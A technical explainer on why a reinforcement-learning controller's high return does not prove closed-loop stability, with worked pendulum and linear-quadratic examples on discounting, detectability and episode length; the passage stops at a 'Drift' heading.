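# Why a high return does not show that a learned controller is stable

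## Return, feedback loops and what stability means

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a physical system, such as a robot arm, a drone or a motor with a pendulum on its shaft, and after every action a reward function scores how well things are going, with higher scores being better. The sum of these scores over a run is called the return. Training adjusts the controller to make the return as high as possible, and researchers usually compare learned controllers by their returns.

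Control engineers study a machine's stability, which covers whether it settles where it should, from which starting states it does so, and whether it recovers after a disturbance. A controller can earn a high return while the system it controls is unstable, although high return and stability often occur together.

### The closed loop

Take a rigid pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Two numbers describe its state x: the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The action u is the motor's torque. Suppose the motor updates its torque fifty times a second. With the torque scaled to the pendulum's inertia, and a pendulum about a metre long, each step changes the state roughly like this:

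θ(k+1) = θ(k) + 0.02 ω(k)

ω(k+1) = ω(k) + 0.02 (10 sin θ(k) + u(k))

The term 10 sin θ is gravity, which pulls the pendulum further over once it leans. Write f for the whole rule, so that x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action; "controller" means the same thing. Putting the policy's action into f gives

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))).

This equation has no free input left, so the starting state determines the entire run. Engineers call it the closed loop because the state feeds back into the action that produces the next state. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) studies learned policies in this form. Reinforcement learning often trains policies that choose actions partly at random, but Long et al. note that only the most likely action is used at test time, so the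 loop is deterministic.

A simple policy for the pendulum is u = −20θ − 4ω. Near upright, the first term pushes the pendulum back about twice as hard as gravity pulls it away, and the second term slows its motion, so the pendulum settles upright. If the 20 is changed to a 5, the push is weaker than gravity near upright, and the pendulum sags to one side and comes to rest about 109 degrees from upright, where motor and gravity balance.

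Stability is a property of the whole feedback loop, which includes the system as well as the policy. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) illustrate this with two simple systems in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*. In one, x changes at the rate −x + u; in the other, which has a stronger actuator, x changes at the rate −x + 20u. The loop is stable if the slope of the policy (how much u rises per unit of x) is below 1 in the weak system and below 0.05 in the strong one. The policy u = 0.5x therefore makes x shrink in the weak system and grow without bound in the strong one. Stability also depends on how often the controller updates. If the weak system's controller updates only every tenth of a second, their formula adds a lower limit of −19 on the slope, because a stronger correction, held for that long, overshoots by more than the original error.

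### Return and cost

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards r:

r(x(0), u(0)) + γ r(x(1), u(1)) + γ² r(x(2), u(2)) + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five hundred steps ahead for less than 1 per cent. The undiscounted sum of rewards over an endless run can be infinite. Discounting keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards stay bounded, and so does stopping the run after a set number of steps.

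Training usually aims for a policy that maximises the expected return over a given distribution of starting states, rather than the return of one particular run. Ororbia and Mali (2022) state this goal in *Active Predicting Coding*, where they train simulated robots. In practice, an evaluator starts the system many times and averages the returns.

Control texts turn the sign round and minimise a cost. Long and colleagues write the cost from a starting state x(0) as

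J(x(0)) = Σ γ^k ℓ(x(k), π(x(k))), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where ℓ is the cost of a single step. For the pendulum ℓ might be θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u², which is zero only when the pendulum stands upright and still with the motor off. If r = −ℓ, minimising the cost and maximising the return are the same problem. J, taken as a function of the starting state under a fixed policy, is that policy's value function.

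### What "stable" means

An equilibrium is a state x* in which the closed loop stays if it starts there, so x* = f(x*, π(x*)). The pendulum is in equilibrium when it is exactly upright, at rest and under zero torque. A pencil balanced on its point is also in equilibrium, but it falls if slightly disturbed, so a state can be an equilibrium without being stable.

The standard definition of stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) gives it for systems that move in steps. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that every run starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at all later steps. The tolerance ε is set first, and δ is then chosen to meet it. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down meets the definition. If it is moved one degree from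 vertical and released, it swings forever but never goes more than one degree to either side.

It never comes to rest, though, and a controller usually has to bring the system to rest. Asymptotic stability also requires runs that start near the equilibrium to converge to it. The balancing policy u = −20θ − 4ω achieves this for the upright pendulum.

Convergence to an equilibrium does not by itself make that equilibrium stable. Imagine a motor that can push only clockwise, with a policy that brings the pendulum to rest upright from any starting position. A pendulum leaning slightly anticlockwise goes straight back up, but one leaning slightly clockwise has to travel almost a full turn. Every run ends upright, but those that start with a clockwise lean, however small, swing through the bottom first, so upright is not a stable equilibrium.

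Rawlings also gives a stronger definition, which combines staying close and converging in one inequality. The distance from the equilibrium after i steps must be at most β(d, i), where d is the starting distance. The bound β must grow with d, vanish at d = 0 and shrink to zero as i increases. An example is β = 3d × 0.9^i. With this bound, a run that starts at distance 2 never gets further than 6 from the equilibrium, and it stays within 1 from step 18 onwards. The two definitions agree for a continuous closed loop, but they can differ when the policy jumps from one action to another at some boundary in the state space.

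The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium, and for real machines it is often small. Suppose the pendulum's motor can supply a scaled torque of at most 5. The torque from gravity exceeds that once the lean passes 30 degrees, so a pendulum released at rest from 40 degrees falls under any policy. That state is in the region of attraction only if the controller can swing the pendulum back up from below.

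Some loops settle into a repeating motion instead of a fixed state. A limit cycle is an isolated repeating orbit, and if it attracts, nearby runs settle into it. A pendulum clock works this way. If its swing starts a little too wide or too narrow, it returns to the same width. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but its orbits aren't isolated because it has a different one for every width of swing. To cover oscillators, Rawlings replaces the equilibrium in the definitions with a set of states that the loop never leaves, and measures each run's distance from that set. A clock needs an attracting orbit, but in a balancing task, a pendulum that rocks steadily three degrees either way forever has failed to settle.

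A digital controller may also be unable to converge exactly, because it holds each action constant until its next update. *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a weaker property, practical stability. Given a large starting ball around the target and a small target ball inside it, every run from the starting ball must remain bounded, enter the target ball within a time that depends only on the two radii, and stay there, provided the controller updates often enough. For example, a motor that can only push full left or full right leaves a pendulum trembling about upright, and faster updates reduce the trembling but don't end it.

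### An average and a guarantee

The return that an evaluator reports is one number, averaged over starting states and either weighted towards early steps or cut off at the end of the run. Stability is a yes-or-no property that depends on all starting states near the equilibrium and all future steps.

A controller that sometimes fails can score better than one that never does. Suppose one controller balances the pendulum from 99 starts out of 100 at a cost of 10 each, and drops it from the remaining start at a cost of 200. Its average cost is 11.9. Another controller balances the pendulum from all 100 starts at a cost of 13 each. The first controller has the lower average cost, and the average alone doesn't reveal its failure. If the failing start is far from upright, the failure shows only that this start is outside the region of attraction. Upright may still be asymptotically stable in Lyapunov's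 sense for closer starts.

The return also depends on the reward function, which does not appear in the closed-loop equation. Doubling the penalty on torque changes a fixed controller's score but not the pendulum's motion. The reward does influence which controller training produces, and therefore the closed loop, but it does not ensure that the loop is stable. Many reinforcement learning methods train a "critic", a neural network that estimates the value function, and use its estimates to choose actions. Osinenko and colleagues point out that because the critic is only an approximation, there is in general no guarantee that those actions stabilise the system. Even exact optimal values would not guarantee stability, because with discounting the best-scoring controller can be unstable.

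### Stable training is something else

The word "stable" is common in reinforcement learning papers, where it usually describes the training. Researchers call training stable if the learning curve, which plots return against the number of training episodes, climbs steadily and does not collapse. Ororbia and Mali use the word in this sense when they report that their robot-control agent "can learn stably" from sparse rewards. Stability in this sense is about whether the network weights settle down over successive updates, whereas closed-loop stability is about how the pendulum moves while the weights stay fixed.

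An experiment by Song and colleagues shows that stable training does not guarantee a stable controller. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm) to train a controller to press a simulated peg against a surface at a chosen position with a chosen force. The learning curve was steady, but when they ran 8,000 test trajectories at each of several points in training, the peg oscillated or drifted away from its goal in some of them. The share of these trajectories stayed below half a per cent, but it grew as training went on.

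A second version added constraints to keep the closed loop stable, and the oscillation and drift disappeared. With very large networks for both the policy and the critic, however, this version's learning curve became erratic, and it learned the task again only when the critic was made smaller. A smooth learning curve is useful for judging the optimiser, but it is weak evidence of how steadily the peg moves.

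"Objective mismatch" also has two meanings. It can mean the gap between maximising return and wanting a stable loop. In model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a model that predicts the system's next state, it means the gap between the model's prediction accuracy and its usefulness for control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues introduced this second meaning in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), after they found that better one-step predictions did not always go with better control. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses the phrase the same way.

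### Kalman's warning

Engineers were confusing optimality with stability before reinforcement learning existed. In "Contributions to the theory of optimal control" (1960), one of the field's founding papers, Rudolf Kalman complained that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that a system under an optimal control law must be stable (quoted in Song and colleagues).

Song and colleagues give the example of model predictive control, which the process industries adopted despite the warning, years before theorists had worked out when it is stable. In this method, the controller computes the optimal sequence of actions over the next N steps, applies the first, and then computes again. Each plan is optimal only over those N steps, so it can leave the system in a bad state at step N+1. The industries avoided trouble by using a large enough N. Theorists later found that in some loops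 where the control law and the value function are discontinuous, an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise the system.

Kalman and Bertram (1960) set out Lyapunov's "second method" for control engineers, with a companion paper for systems that change in discrete time steps. The method establishes stability without solving for each run separately.

### Lyapunov functions

The second method needs a function V that assigns a number to every state. Place the equilibrium at x = 0. Long and colleagues call a continuous V a Lyapunov function for the closed loop if

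V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other state x, and

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other state x.

If such a function exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Rawlings's version makes "greater" and "less" precise by requiring V to lie between two increasing functions of the distance from the equilibrium and to fall at every step by at least the value of a third such function. If these bounds hold on a set of states that the loop never leaves, the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

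V is like a bowl over the state space, with its lowest point above the equilibrium. Each step of the closed loop takes the state to a lower point on the bowl. A run that starts inside one of the bowl's contour lines can never cross it outwards, so it stays close to the equilibrium, and because it keeps descending, it ends at the bottom. Energy is such a function for a hanging pendulum with friction. It is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and positive otherwise, and for swings that stop short of the top, friction reduces it at every step, whichever way the pendulum is moving.

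The Lyapunov function for a learned policy need not be a physical energy. The value function is a natural candidate because it is a cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but Long and colleagues note that discounting can prevent it from decreasing at every step, as a Lyapunov function must.

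## How discounting can make the best-scoring controller unstable

Besides spoiling the value function as a Lyapunov function, discounting can make the controller with the highest possible return unstable. Long and colleagues take a small example of this from *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017). The state is a single number x, which doubles at every step unless the action u counters it:

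x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k).

The cost of a step is x² + u². Nothing limits the size of u, so stabilising this system is easy. For instance, the policy u = −2x brings x to zero in one step from any start.

### The optimal gain

A linear system with a quadratic cost has an optimal controller that engineers call the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The lowest achievable cost from x is then Px² for some number P, and the best action is the u that minimises

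x² + u² + γP(2x + u)².

The first two terms are the cost of the current step, and the last is the discounted cost of everything after it. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the policy and the closed loop:

u = −[2γP / (1 + γP)] x

x(k+1) = [2 / (1 + γP)] x(k)

The loop multiplies x by 2/(1 + γP) at every step, so x shrinks if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

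P is still unknown. Putting the optimal action back into the expression above gives P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP), and writing q for γP turns this into a quadratic equation:

q² + (1 − 5γ)q − γ = 0.

Because a cost cannot be negative, q is the equation's positive root. The multiplier 2/(1 + q) is below 1 exactly when q is above 1. At q = 1 the equation becomes 2 − 6γ = 0, so γ = 1/3. Because q rises with γ, the optimal loop is stable for every γ above 1/3 and unstable for every γ below it.

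| γ | Optimal policy | Multiplier per step | Optimal cost from x(0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | u = −1.618x | 0.382 | 4.236 x(0)² |
| 0.9 | u = −1.578x | 0.422 | 4.156 x(0)² |
| 0.5 | u = −1.281x | 0.719 | 3.562 x(0)² |
| 1/3 | u = −x | 1 | 3 x(0)² |
| 0.3 | u = −0.920x | 1.080 | 2.840 x(0)² |
| 0.1 | u = −0.266x | 1.734 | 1.531 x(0)² |

As γ falls, the optimal controller pushes less, because a push incurs a penalty of u² immediately, while its benefit, a smaller x, starts at the next step and is discounted more heavily. At γ = 0.3 the optimal push is too weak to cancel the system's growth, so x grows by 8 per cent a step. The value function 2.840x² therefore rises by about 17 per cent a step along every run.

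The policy u = −0.920x is the exact optimum at γ = 0.3, so a perfect learning algorithm with unlimited data would find it.

### Two controllers with the same return

An evaluator might hope that unstable controllers are at least rare among those with a good return, or that a strict enough pass mark would exclude them. The same system rules this out. Under any linear policy u = kx, the multiplier is m = 2 + k, and the costs of successive steps form a geometric series. As long as γm² is below 1, the series adds up to

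(1 + k²) / (1 − γm²) × x(0)².

Take γ = 0.3 and compare u = −1.1x with u = −0.768x. The multipliers are 0.9 and 1.232. The costs are 2.21/0.757 and 1.590/0.545, and both come to 2.919 x(0)². (The match is exact if the gain of the second policy is −0.7676….) Both costs are proportional to x(0)², so the two policies tie from every starting state, not just on average. Yet one brings x to zero and the other sends it to infinity. Starting from x = 1, their runs look like this:

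| Step | x under u = −1.1x | Discounted cost of the step | x under u = −0.768x | Discounted cost of the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.210 | 1 | 1.590 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.537 | 1.23 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.130 | 1.52 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 2.84 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.000002 | 8.06 | 0.0006 |

The diverging policy uses smaller actions, so its cost on the first step is 0.62 lower. Higher costs over the next few steps offset this, and after that the discount shrinks the costs faster than x² grows. By step 50 the state is about 34,000, but the weight on that step's cost is below 10⁻²⁶.

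Any threshold on the return that admits one of these two controllers also admits the other. A stricter threshold makes the problem worse. Every linear policy that stabilises the system has a cost above 2.857 x(0)², which is the cost of the borderline policy u = −x that holds x at its starting value. Unstable policies with multipliers between 1 and about 1.154 have lower costs than that. If the maximum allowed cost were 2.85 x(0)², every linear controller that passed would be unstable.

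The evaluator could identify the diverging policy by scoring without the discount. Over the first ten steps, the diverging policy has an undiscounted cost of about 196, compared with about 10 for the other policy. Changing the evaluation does not help with training, because an algorithm that maximises the discounted return still moves towards u = −0.920x.

### Discounting is equivalent to controlling a calmer system

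A linear system with several state variables follows x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where A and B are matrices. Under a linear policy u = Kx, the closed loop is x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k). The eigenvalues of A + BK are the factors by which the loop's basic patterns of motion grow or shrink per step, so the loop is stable when every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. In the scalar example, the only eigenvalue is the multiplier.

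*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) contains a short derivation of the rule. Shrink the state and the action a little more at each step by defining

x̂(k) = γ^(k/2) x(k) and û(k) = γ^(k/2) u(k).

The cost is quadratic, so squaring the shrunken variables produces exactly the factor γ^k, and the discounted cost of the original run equals the undiscounted cost of the shrunken one. The shrunken variables obey

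x̂(k+1) = √γ A x̂(k) + √γ B û(k).

Discounted control of the pair (A, B) is therefore the same problem as undiscounted control of the pair (√γA, √γB), in which the state grows more slowly. Gaitsgory and colleagues found no published reference for this fact, though it seemed to be known anecdotally. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021) call it folklore in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*.

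At γ = 0.3, √γ is 0.548, so the scaled version of the doubling system grows by only 9.5 per cent a step. The optimal controller stabilises this scaled system with a multiplier of 0.591. The real system doesn't have the factor √γ, so its multiplier under the same controller is 0.591/0.548 = 1.080, which makes it unstable.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that a linear controller has a finite discounted cost from every starting state if and only if √γ(A + BK) is stable, which means the eigenvalues of A + BK must be smaller than 1/√γ in magnitude. At γ = 0.3 this limit is 1.83, so a controller under which the state grows by 80 per cent a step still has a finite cost. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves the same equivalence for policies that add random noise to their actions, under assumptions that include starting states spread in every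 direction. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) defines the set of controllers with finite cost in the same way. This set contains every stabilising controller and usually many others. It shrinks as γ rises, and it excludes all unstable controllers only at γ = 1.

The rescaling doesn't apply as neatly to nonlinear systems, but a weaker form of the point still holds. Granzotto (2019), in *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*, observes that a finite discounted cost forces only the product of γ^k and the step cost to go to zero, so the step cost itself may diverge.

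A matching rule holds in continuous time. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) weights the cost at time s by e^(−s/τ), where τ is a time constant in seconds. It shows that discounted control of dx/dt = Ax + Bu has the same value function as undiscounted control with A replaced by A − I/(2τ), where I is the identity matrix. A continuous-time system is stable when the real parts of its eigenvalues are all negative, and subtracting I/(2τ) lowers each real part by 1/(2τ). The paper describes the effect of the discount as "controlling a more stable system".

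Zhang and Jia (2025), in *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method*, use the same shift for systems with random disturbances. In an example with two state variables, the fastest pattern of motion grows at a rate of about 5.9 per unit of time without control, ignoring the noise. They discount the cost at the very heavy rate of 58. The resulting optimal policy lowers the growth rate to about 3.2, but the system is still unstable.

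### Is a discount factor of 0.99 safe?

Practitioners rarely train at γ = 0.3. They commonly use about 0.99, which would be safe on the doubling system. But γ is a discount per step, and a step can last a tenth of a second or a thousandth. Stability depends on how heavy the discount is per second, compared with how fast the physical system moves.

Consider dx/dt = 2x + u, with x² and u² equally weighted in the cost. Left alone, x doubles every 0.35 seconds. Let ρ be the discount rate per second, so that ρ = 1/τ and costs at time t carry the weight e^(−ρt). By the rule of You and colleagues, the optimal controller for this problem is the undiscounted one for a system with growth rate a = 2 − ρ/2. The continuous-time equation for P is then

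2aP − P² + 1 = 0,

and its positive root is P = a + √(a² + 1). The optimal policy is u = −Px. Applied to the real system, it gives the closed-loop rate

2 − P = ρ/2 − √((2 − ρ/2)² + 1).

This rate is negative, and the loop is stable, when (ρ/2)² is less than (2 − ρ/2)² + 1. The (ρ/2)² terms cancel and leave 2ρ < 5, so the optimal controller is stable only if the discount rate is below 2.5 per second.

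A factor of γ per step at f steps per second amounts to a discount rate of −f ln γ. For γ = 0.99 that is about 0.01005f, with these results:

| Control frequency | Discount rate per second | Closed-loop rate per second | Behaviour of x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 Hz | 0.50 | −1.76 | halves every 0.39 s |
| 200 Hz | 2.01 | −0.41 | halves every 1.7 s |
| 500 Hz | 5.03 | +1.39 | doubles every 0.50 s |
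| 1,000 Hz | 10.05 | +1.84 | doubles every 0.38 s |

The crossover is at about 249 Hz. The table assumes continuous control, but the crossover is almost the same for a digital controller that holds each action until its next update. At 500 Hz and γ = 0.99, the optimal controller only slows the divergence, increasing the doubling time from 0.35 seconds to half a second.

γ = 0.99 gives substantial weight to roughly the next hundred steps. At 50 Hz those steps cover two seconds, during which an uncontrolled x would grow more than fiftyfold, so failing to control it clearly lowers the return. At 500 Hz they cover a fifth of a second, in which x grows by only 50%. An engineer who speeds up a control loop from 50 to 500 Hz has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.999 to keep the same discount per second. If the problem is set in continuous time, with τ in seconds, changing the update frequency doesn't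 affect the discount rate.

The optimal controller for the upright pendulum stays stable under a heavier discount. The cost here is θ² + 0.1ω² + Ru², where R is the weight on torque, and the gravity term is still 10 per radian of lean. The same method gives a stable optimum as long as ρ is below √(10 + 1/(10R)). With R = 0.001, the limit is 10.5 per second, which γ = 0.99 reaches only at a control frequency of about 1,040 Hz. With R = 1, which penalizes torque more heavily, the limit drops to 3.2 per second and the frequency to about 316 Hz. Beyond the limit, the optimal torque is weaker than gravity near upright, and the pendulum sags to one side as it does under u = −5θ − 4ω.

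In both systems, the best-scoring controller is stable for any weights in the cost if the discount rate is below the uncontrolled growth rate, which is 2 per second for the scalar system and about 3.2 per second for the pendulum. This rule fails for some systems in which the state variables affect each other.

### An optimal controller that destabilises a stable system

De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, study a system with two state variables:

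x₁(k+1) = −0.97x₁(k) + 2u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 3.88x₁(k) + 0.97x₂(k) − u(k)

The cost of each step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². The system is stable without a controller. With u = 0, both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.97, so the state decays slowly to zero in every run.

For step costs of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with Q and R as matrices of weights, de Brusse and colleagues obtain the optimal gain K from the discounted Riccati equation:

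P = Q + γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

K = −γ(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The versions printed in Long and colleagues omit some factors of γ, but the gain they report for the doubling system is correct. De Brusse and colleagues solved the equation for γ between 0 and 1 and computed the eigenvalues of A + BK. The optimal loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. In the middle range, the best-scoring controller destabilises a system that would have settled without control.

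The reason is a delayed side effect of the action. A push of one unit lowers x₂ by 1 at the next step, but it also raises x₁ by 2. One step later, x₁ feeds into x₂ with a factor of 3.88, and the original push has raised x₂ by a net 6.79. Using u to reduce x₂ is therefore a good idea over one step but a bad one over two.

At γ = 0.1, solving the Riccati equation gives the policy u = 0.208x₁ + 0.014x₂. The second term is the harmful trimming of x₂. It is tiny, but it raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.97 to 1.021, so the state doubles about every 33 steps. When γ is close to zero, future costs hardly count, so the optimal controller hardly acts and the system, which is stable on its own, stays stable. At γ = 0.13, the rebound counts for more in the total, the coefficient on x₂ falls to about 0.007, and the loop is stable again.

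So raising γ does not always help. The loop is stable at γ = 0.01, but a designer who raises γ to 0.1 to make the controller look further ahead makes it unstable. Some systems have a single threshold, above which the loop is stable. Gaitsgory and colleagues study a pair of doubling systems, each with its own input, in which the first also feeds into the second. They report stability from γ = 0.312 upwards and instability at 0.311 and below, which is close to the threshold of 1/3 for the single system.

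For these linear problems, De Brusse and colleagues credit Postoyan and colleagues with proving that the optimal controller is always stable for some range of discount factors γ just below 1, provided that a stabilising controller exists and every unstable motion affects the cost. For general nonlinear systems, Postoyan and colleagues prove a practical form of stability, with γ as the adjustable parameter. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the system, as the sampling-rate example shows, and a designer who is learning a controller because the dynamics are unknown cannot compute the required value in advance.

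### Changing the weights in the cost

If γ cannot be changed, a designer can try to make the optimal controller stable by penalising deviations more heavily. This works in the doubling system. Let w be the weight on x² divided by the weight on u². The optimal controller is then stable when γ is above 1/(2 + w). Equal weights give a threshold of 1/3, and doubling the weight on x² lowers it to 1/4. At γ = 0.3, this change reduces the optimal multiplier from 1.080 to 0.880.

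However, the repair depends on knowing how strong the actuator is. If each unit of u moves the state by b instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1/(2 + b²w). With b = 0.5 and the doubled weight, the threshold is 0.4, and the optimum at γ = 0.3 is unstable again. For any γ below one half and any fixed choice of weights, a weak enough actuator makes the optimum unstable. Correcting x with a weak actuator takes large actions, which are heavily penalized, and under a heavy discount the controller gets a higher return by letting x grow.

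Perdomo and colleagues prove a result of this kind for systems with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step when left alone while the other vanishes. They consider γ below 1/4, where discounting is heavy enough that doing nothing has a finite cost. For every such γ and every choice of positive definite weights, some matrix B gives a system that can be stabilised but that the discounted optimum leaves unstable. They call this the "impossibility of reward shaping". The result applies to weights that a designer fixes before knowing the system. For any particular system, some weights may still work, as they do in the doubling system, but finding them requires the knowledge of the dynamics that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

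### Why designers keep the discount

Setting γ to 1 would remove the problem at its source. Granzotto explains why algorithms for learning and approximate optimisation seldom do so. Value iteration, one of the basic methods, starts from a rough guess of the value function and improves it by repeatedly looking one step further ahead. If the cost of a step never exceeds M, and the first guess lies between zero and the true value, the error after n rounds is at most

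γⁿM / (1 − γ).

This bound falls to 0.01M after 5 rounds at γ = 0.3, 917 at γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the bound is infinite, and convergence needs a separate argument. A similar bound on errors in approximating the value function also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Granzotto calls the choice of γ a dilemma between fast convergence and stability. De Brusse and colleagues add that a small γ can let an algorithm learn from less data.

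Perdomo and colleagues use a heavy discount to make the search easier to start, then gradually remove it to avoid the unstable optimum it leads to. Their method, discount annealing, uses the calmer-system equivalence. It begins with γ so low that doing nothing has a finite cost, which gives the search a usable starting point. It then improves the controller by policy gradients, meaning small changes to the gain in the direction that lowers the cost. Next it raises γ until the current controller's cost has gone up by a factor between 2.5 and 8, and improves the controller again under the new γ. It repeats this cycle until γ reaches 1.

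The doubling system shows how raising γ in rounds gets past the range where the optimal controller is unstable. At γ = 0.2 the optimum is u = −0.618x, which gives an unstable loop with a multiplier of 1.382, but its cost stays finite for every γ up to 0.52. Raising γ to 0.45 multiplies this controller's cost by 4.4, which is within the permitted range. The optimum at 0.45 has a multiplier of 0.787, so the loop is now stable, and further rounds move the multiplier towards its undiscounted value of 0.382. The system can diverge under the intermediate controllers, so the search should be run in a simulator.

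For linear systems, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a stabilising controller after a bounded number of rounds, even when the costs and gradients it uses contain small errors. For smooth nonlinear systems, the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Zhang and Jia use the same idea for noisy linear systems but replace the search for the next discount with an explicit formula. In both methods, the controllers from the early, heavily discounted rounds serve only as starting points for later rounds, and their returns do not show whether they would stabilise the real system.

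## States, times and solutions that the return leaves out

When γ is 1, every step of a run counts in full, and the optimal controller for the doubling system is stable. But an unstable controller can still score well if the cost puts no weight on the part of the state that diverges, or if the episode ends before the divergence adds much to the cost. The learning algorithm may also settle on a wrong value function, because the equation it solves can have several solutions.

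### States that cost nothing

Suppose a designer penalises only the action, to save energy. For the doubling system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), each step then has cost u². Setting u = 0 at every step gives a total cost of 0, the lowest possible, but x doubles at every step. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, analyses this example for any growth factor above 1.

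A stabilising policy has to spend something. If the closed loop multiplies x by m at each step, the action is (m − 2)x and the total cost is

(m − 2)² / (1 − m²) × x(0)².

The cost is smallest at m = 1/2, so the lowest-cost stabilising linear policy is u = −1.5x, with a cost of 3x(0)². This policy has a lower return than letting x go to infinity.

Control theorists exclude such cases with a condition called detectability. For a linear system with step cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, they factor Q as CᵀC, so the state enters the cost only through Cx. The problem is detectable if x(k) goes to zero in every run where u(k) and Cx(k) both go to zero. The energy-saving cost fails this condition because its C is zero, so with the motor off, u(k) and Cx(k) are zero at every step while x(k) keeps doubling.

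An endless run has a finite undiscounted cost only if its step costs shrink to zero, so u(k) and Cx(k) must go to zero. If the system is detectable, the whole state must then go to zero too. If some linear policy stabilises the system, the lowest possible cost is finite, so the optimal controller must also be stabilising. This argument requires γ = 1, and de Brusse and colleagues note that detectability is not enough when costs are discounted.

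A cost can satisfy the condition without penalising every state variable. For the pendulum, a cost of θ² + u² is enough, because the angle can't settle at zero while the pendulum is still moving. A cost that covers only a drone's height and thrust fails the condition in a model without air resistance, because the drone can glide sideways at constant speed without adding to the cost.

For nonlinear systems, a test near the target can miss zero-cost states further away. With a cost of ω² + u², the pendulum passes the test near upright, because a leaning pendulum without torque speeds up and so incurs a cost. But a pendulum hanging at rest incurs no cost, since its speed and torque are both zero. A finite total cost therefore shows only that the pendulum comes to rest, possibly at the bottom.

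Bertsekas repairs the energy-saving problem by adding a small penalty δx². With δ = 0.01, the optimal policy is u = −1.502x and its cost is 3.013x(0)². Any positive δ works, because the penalties add up to infinity if the state doubles forever. The lowest cost therefore jumps from 0 at δ = 0 to just above 3x(0)² for small positive δ. The repair also works for nonlinear systems, with any penalty that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. As δ shrinks to zero, the optimal cost approaches the lowest cost among the policies that keep the sum of the penalties finite.

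Some algorithms find the stabilising policy even without the repair. Value iteration on the energy-saving problem starts from a guess Px² and repeatedly replaces P by 4P/(1 + P). If P starts at 0, it stays there. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 2.95 after seven rounds and converges to 3, the value for the stabilising policy. The algorithm then misses the true optimum, P = 0, which is fortunate because the policy for that optimum is unstable.

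After N rounds, P also gives the lowest cost of an N-step episode in which the initial guess sets the penalty on the final state. Starting from P = 0 corresponds to an episode with no such penalty.

### Time after the episode ends

Most evaluations use episodes that simply stop. Consider a loop that multiplies the state by 1.002 at every step, starting from 0.01, and compare it with a controller that rests at a constant error of 0.05. The second controller is stable, though it settles slightly off target. If each step costs x², their totals depend on the length of the episode:

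| Steps | Cost of the growing loop | Cost of the constant error | Final state of the growing loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 0.074 |
| 2,000 | 73.8 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 218,000 | 10 | 29.6 |

Over 1,000 steps, the unstable loop's total penalty is lower by almost a factor of two. Its error passes 0.05 at about step 806, but its small early errors keep the total lower until about step 1,200. At 50 updates a second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 20 seconds, and a minute after it ends the state is near 30.

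The cut-off affects training too. When an episode reaches its time limit, the algorithm has to assign a value to the last state, and counting nothing after it ignores whatever would have happened next. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tests an alternative in which the algorithm adds the critic's estimate of the return still to come. The test used Hopper and Walker, simulated robots with one and two legs. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps and evaluation episodes up to a million. PPO with the added estimate clearly outperformed standard PPO. A million-step run is a far harder test than a 300-step one, but a high return over it still doesn't prove that the controller is stable.

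*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead extends the episode until the discounted remainder is negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.1, its formula adds about 690 steps. The extra steps correct the estimate of the discounted return, but they do not guarantee that slow divergence will be detected, because their number depends on the discount and not on how fast the system moves.

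### Drift

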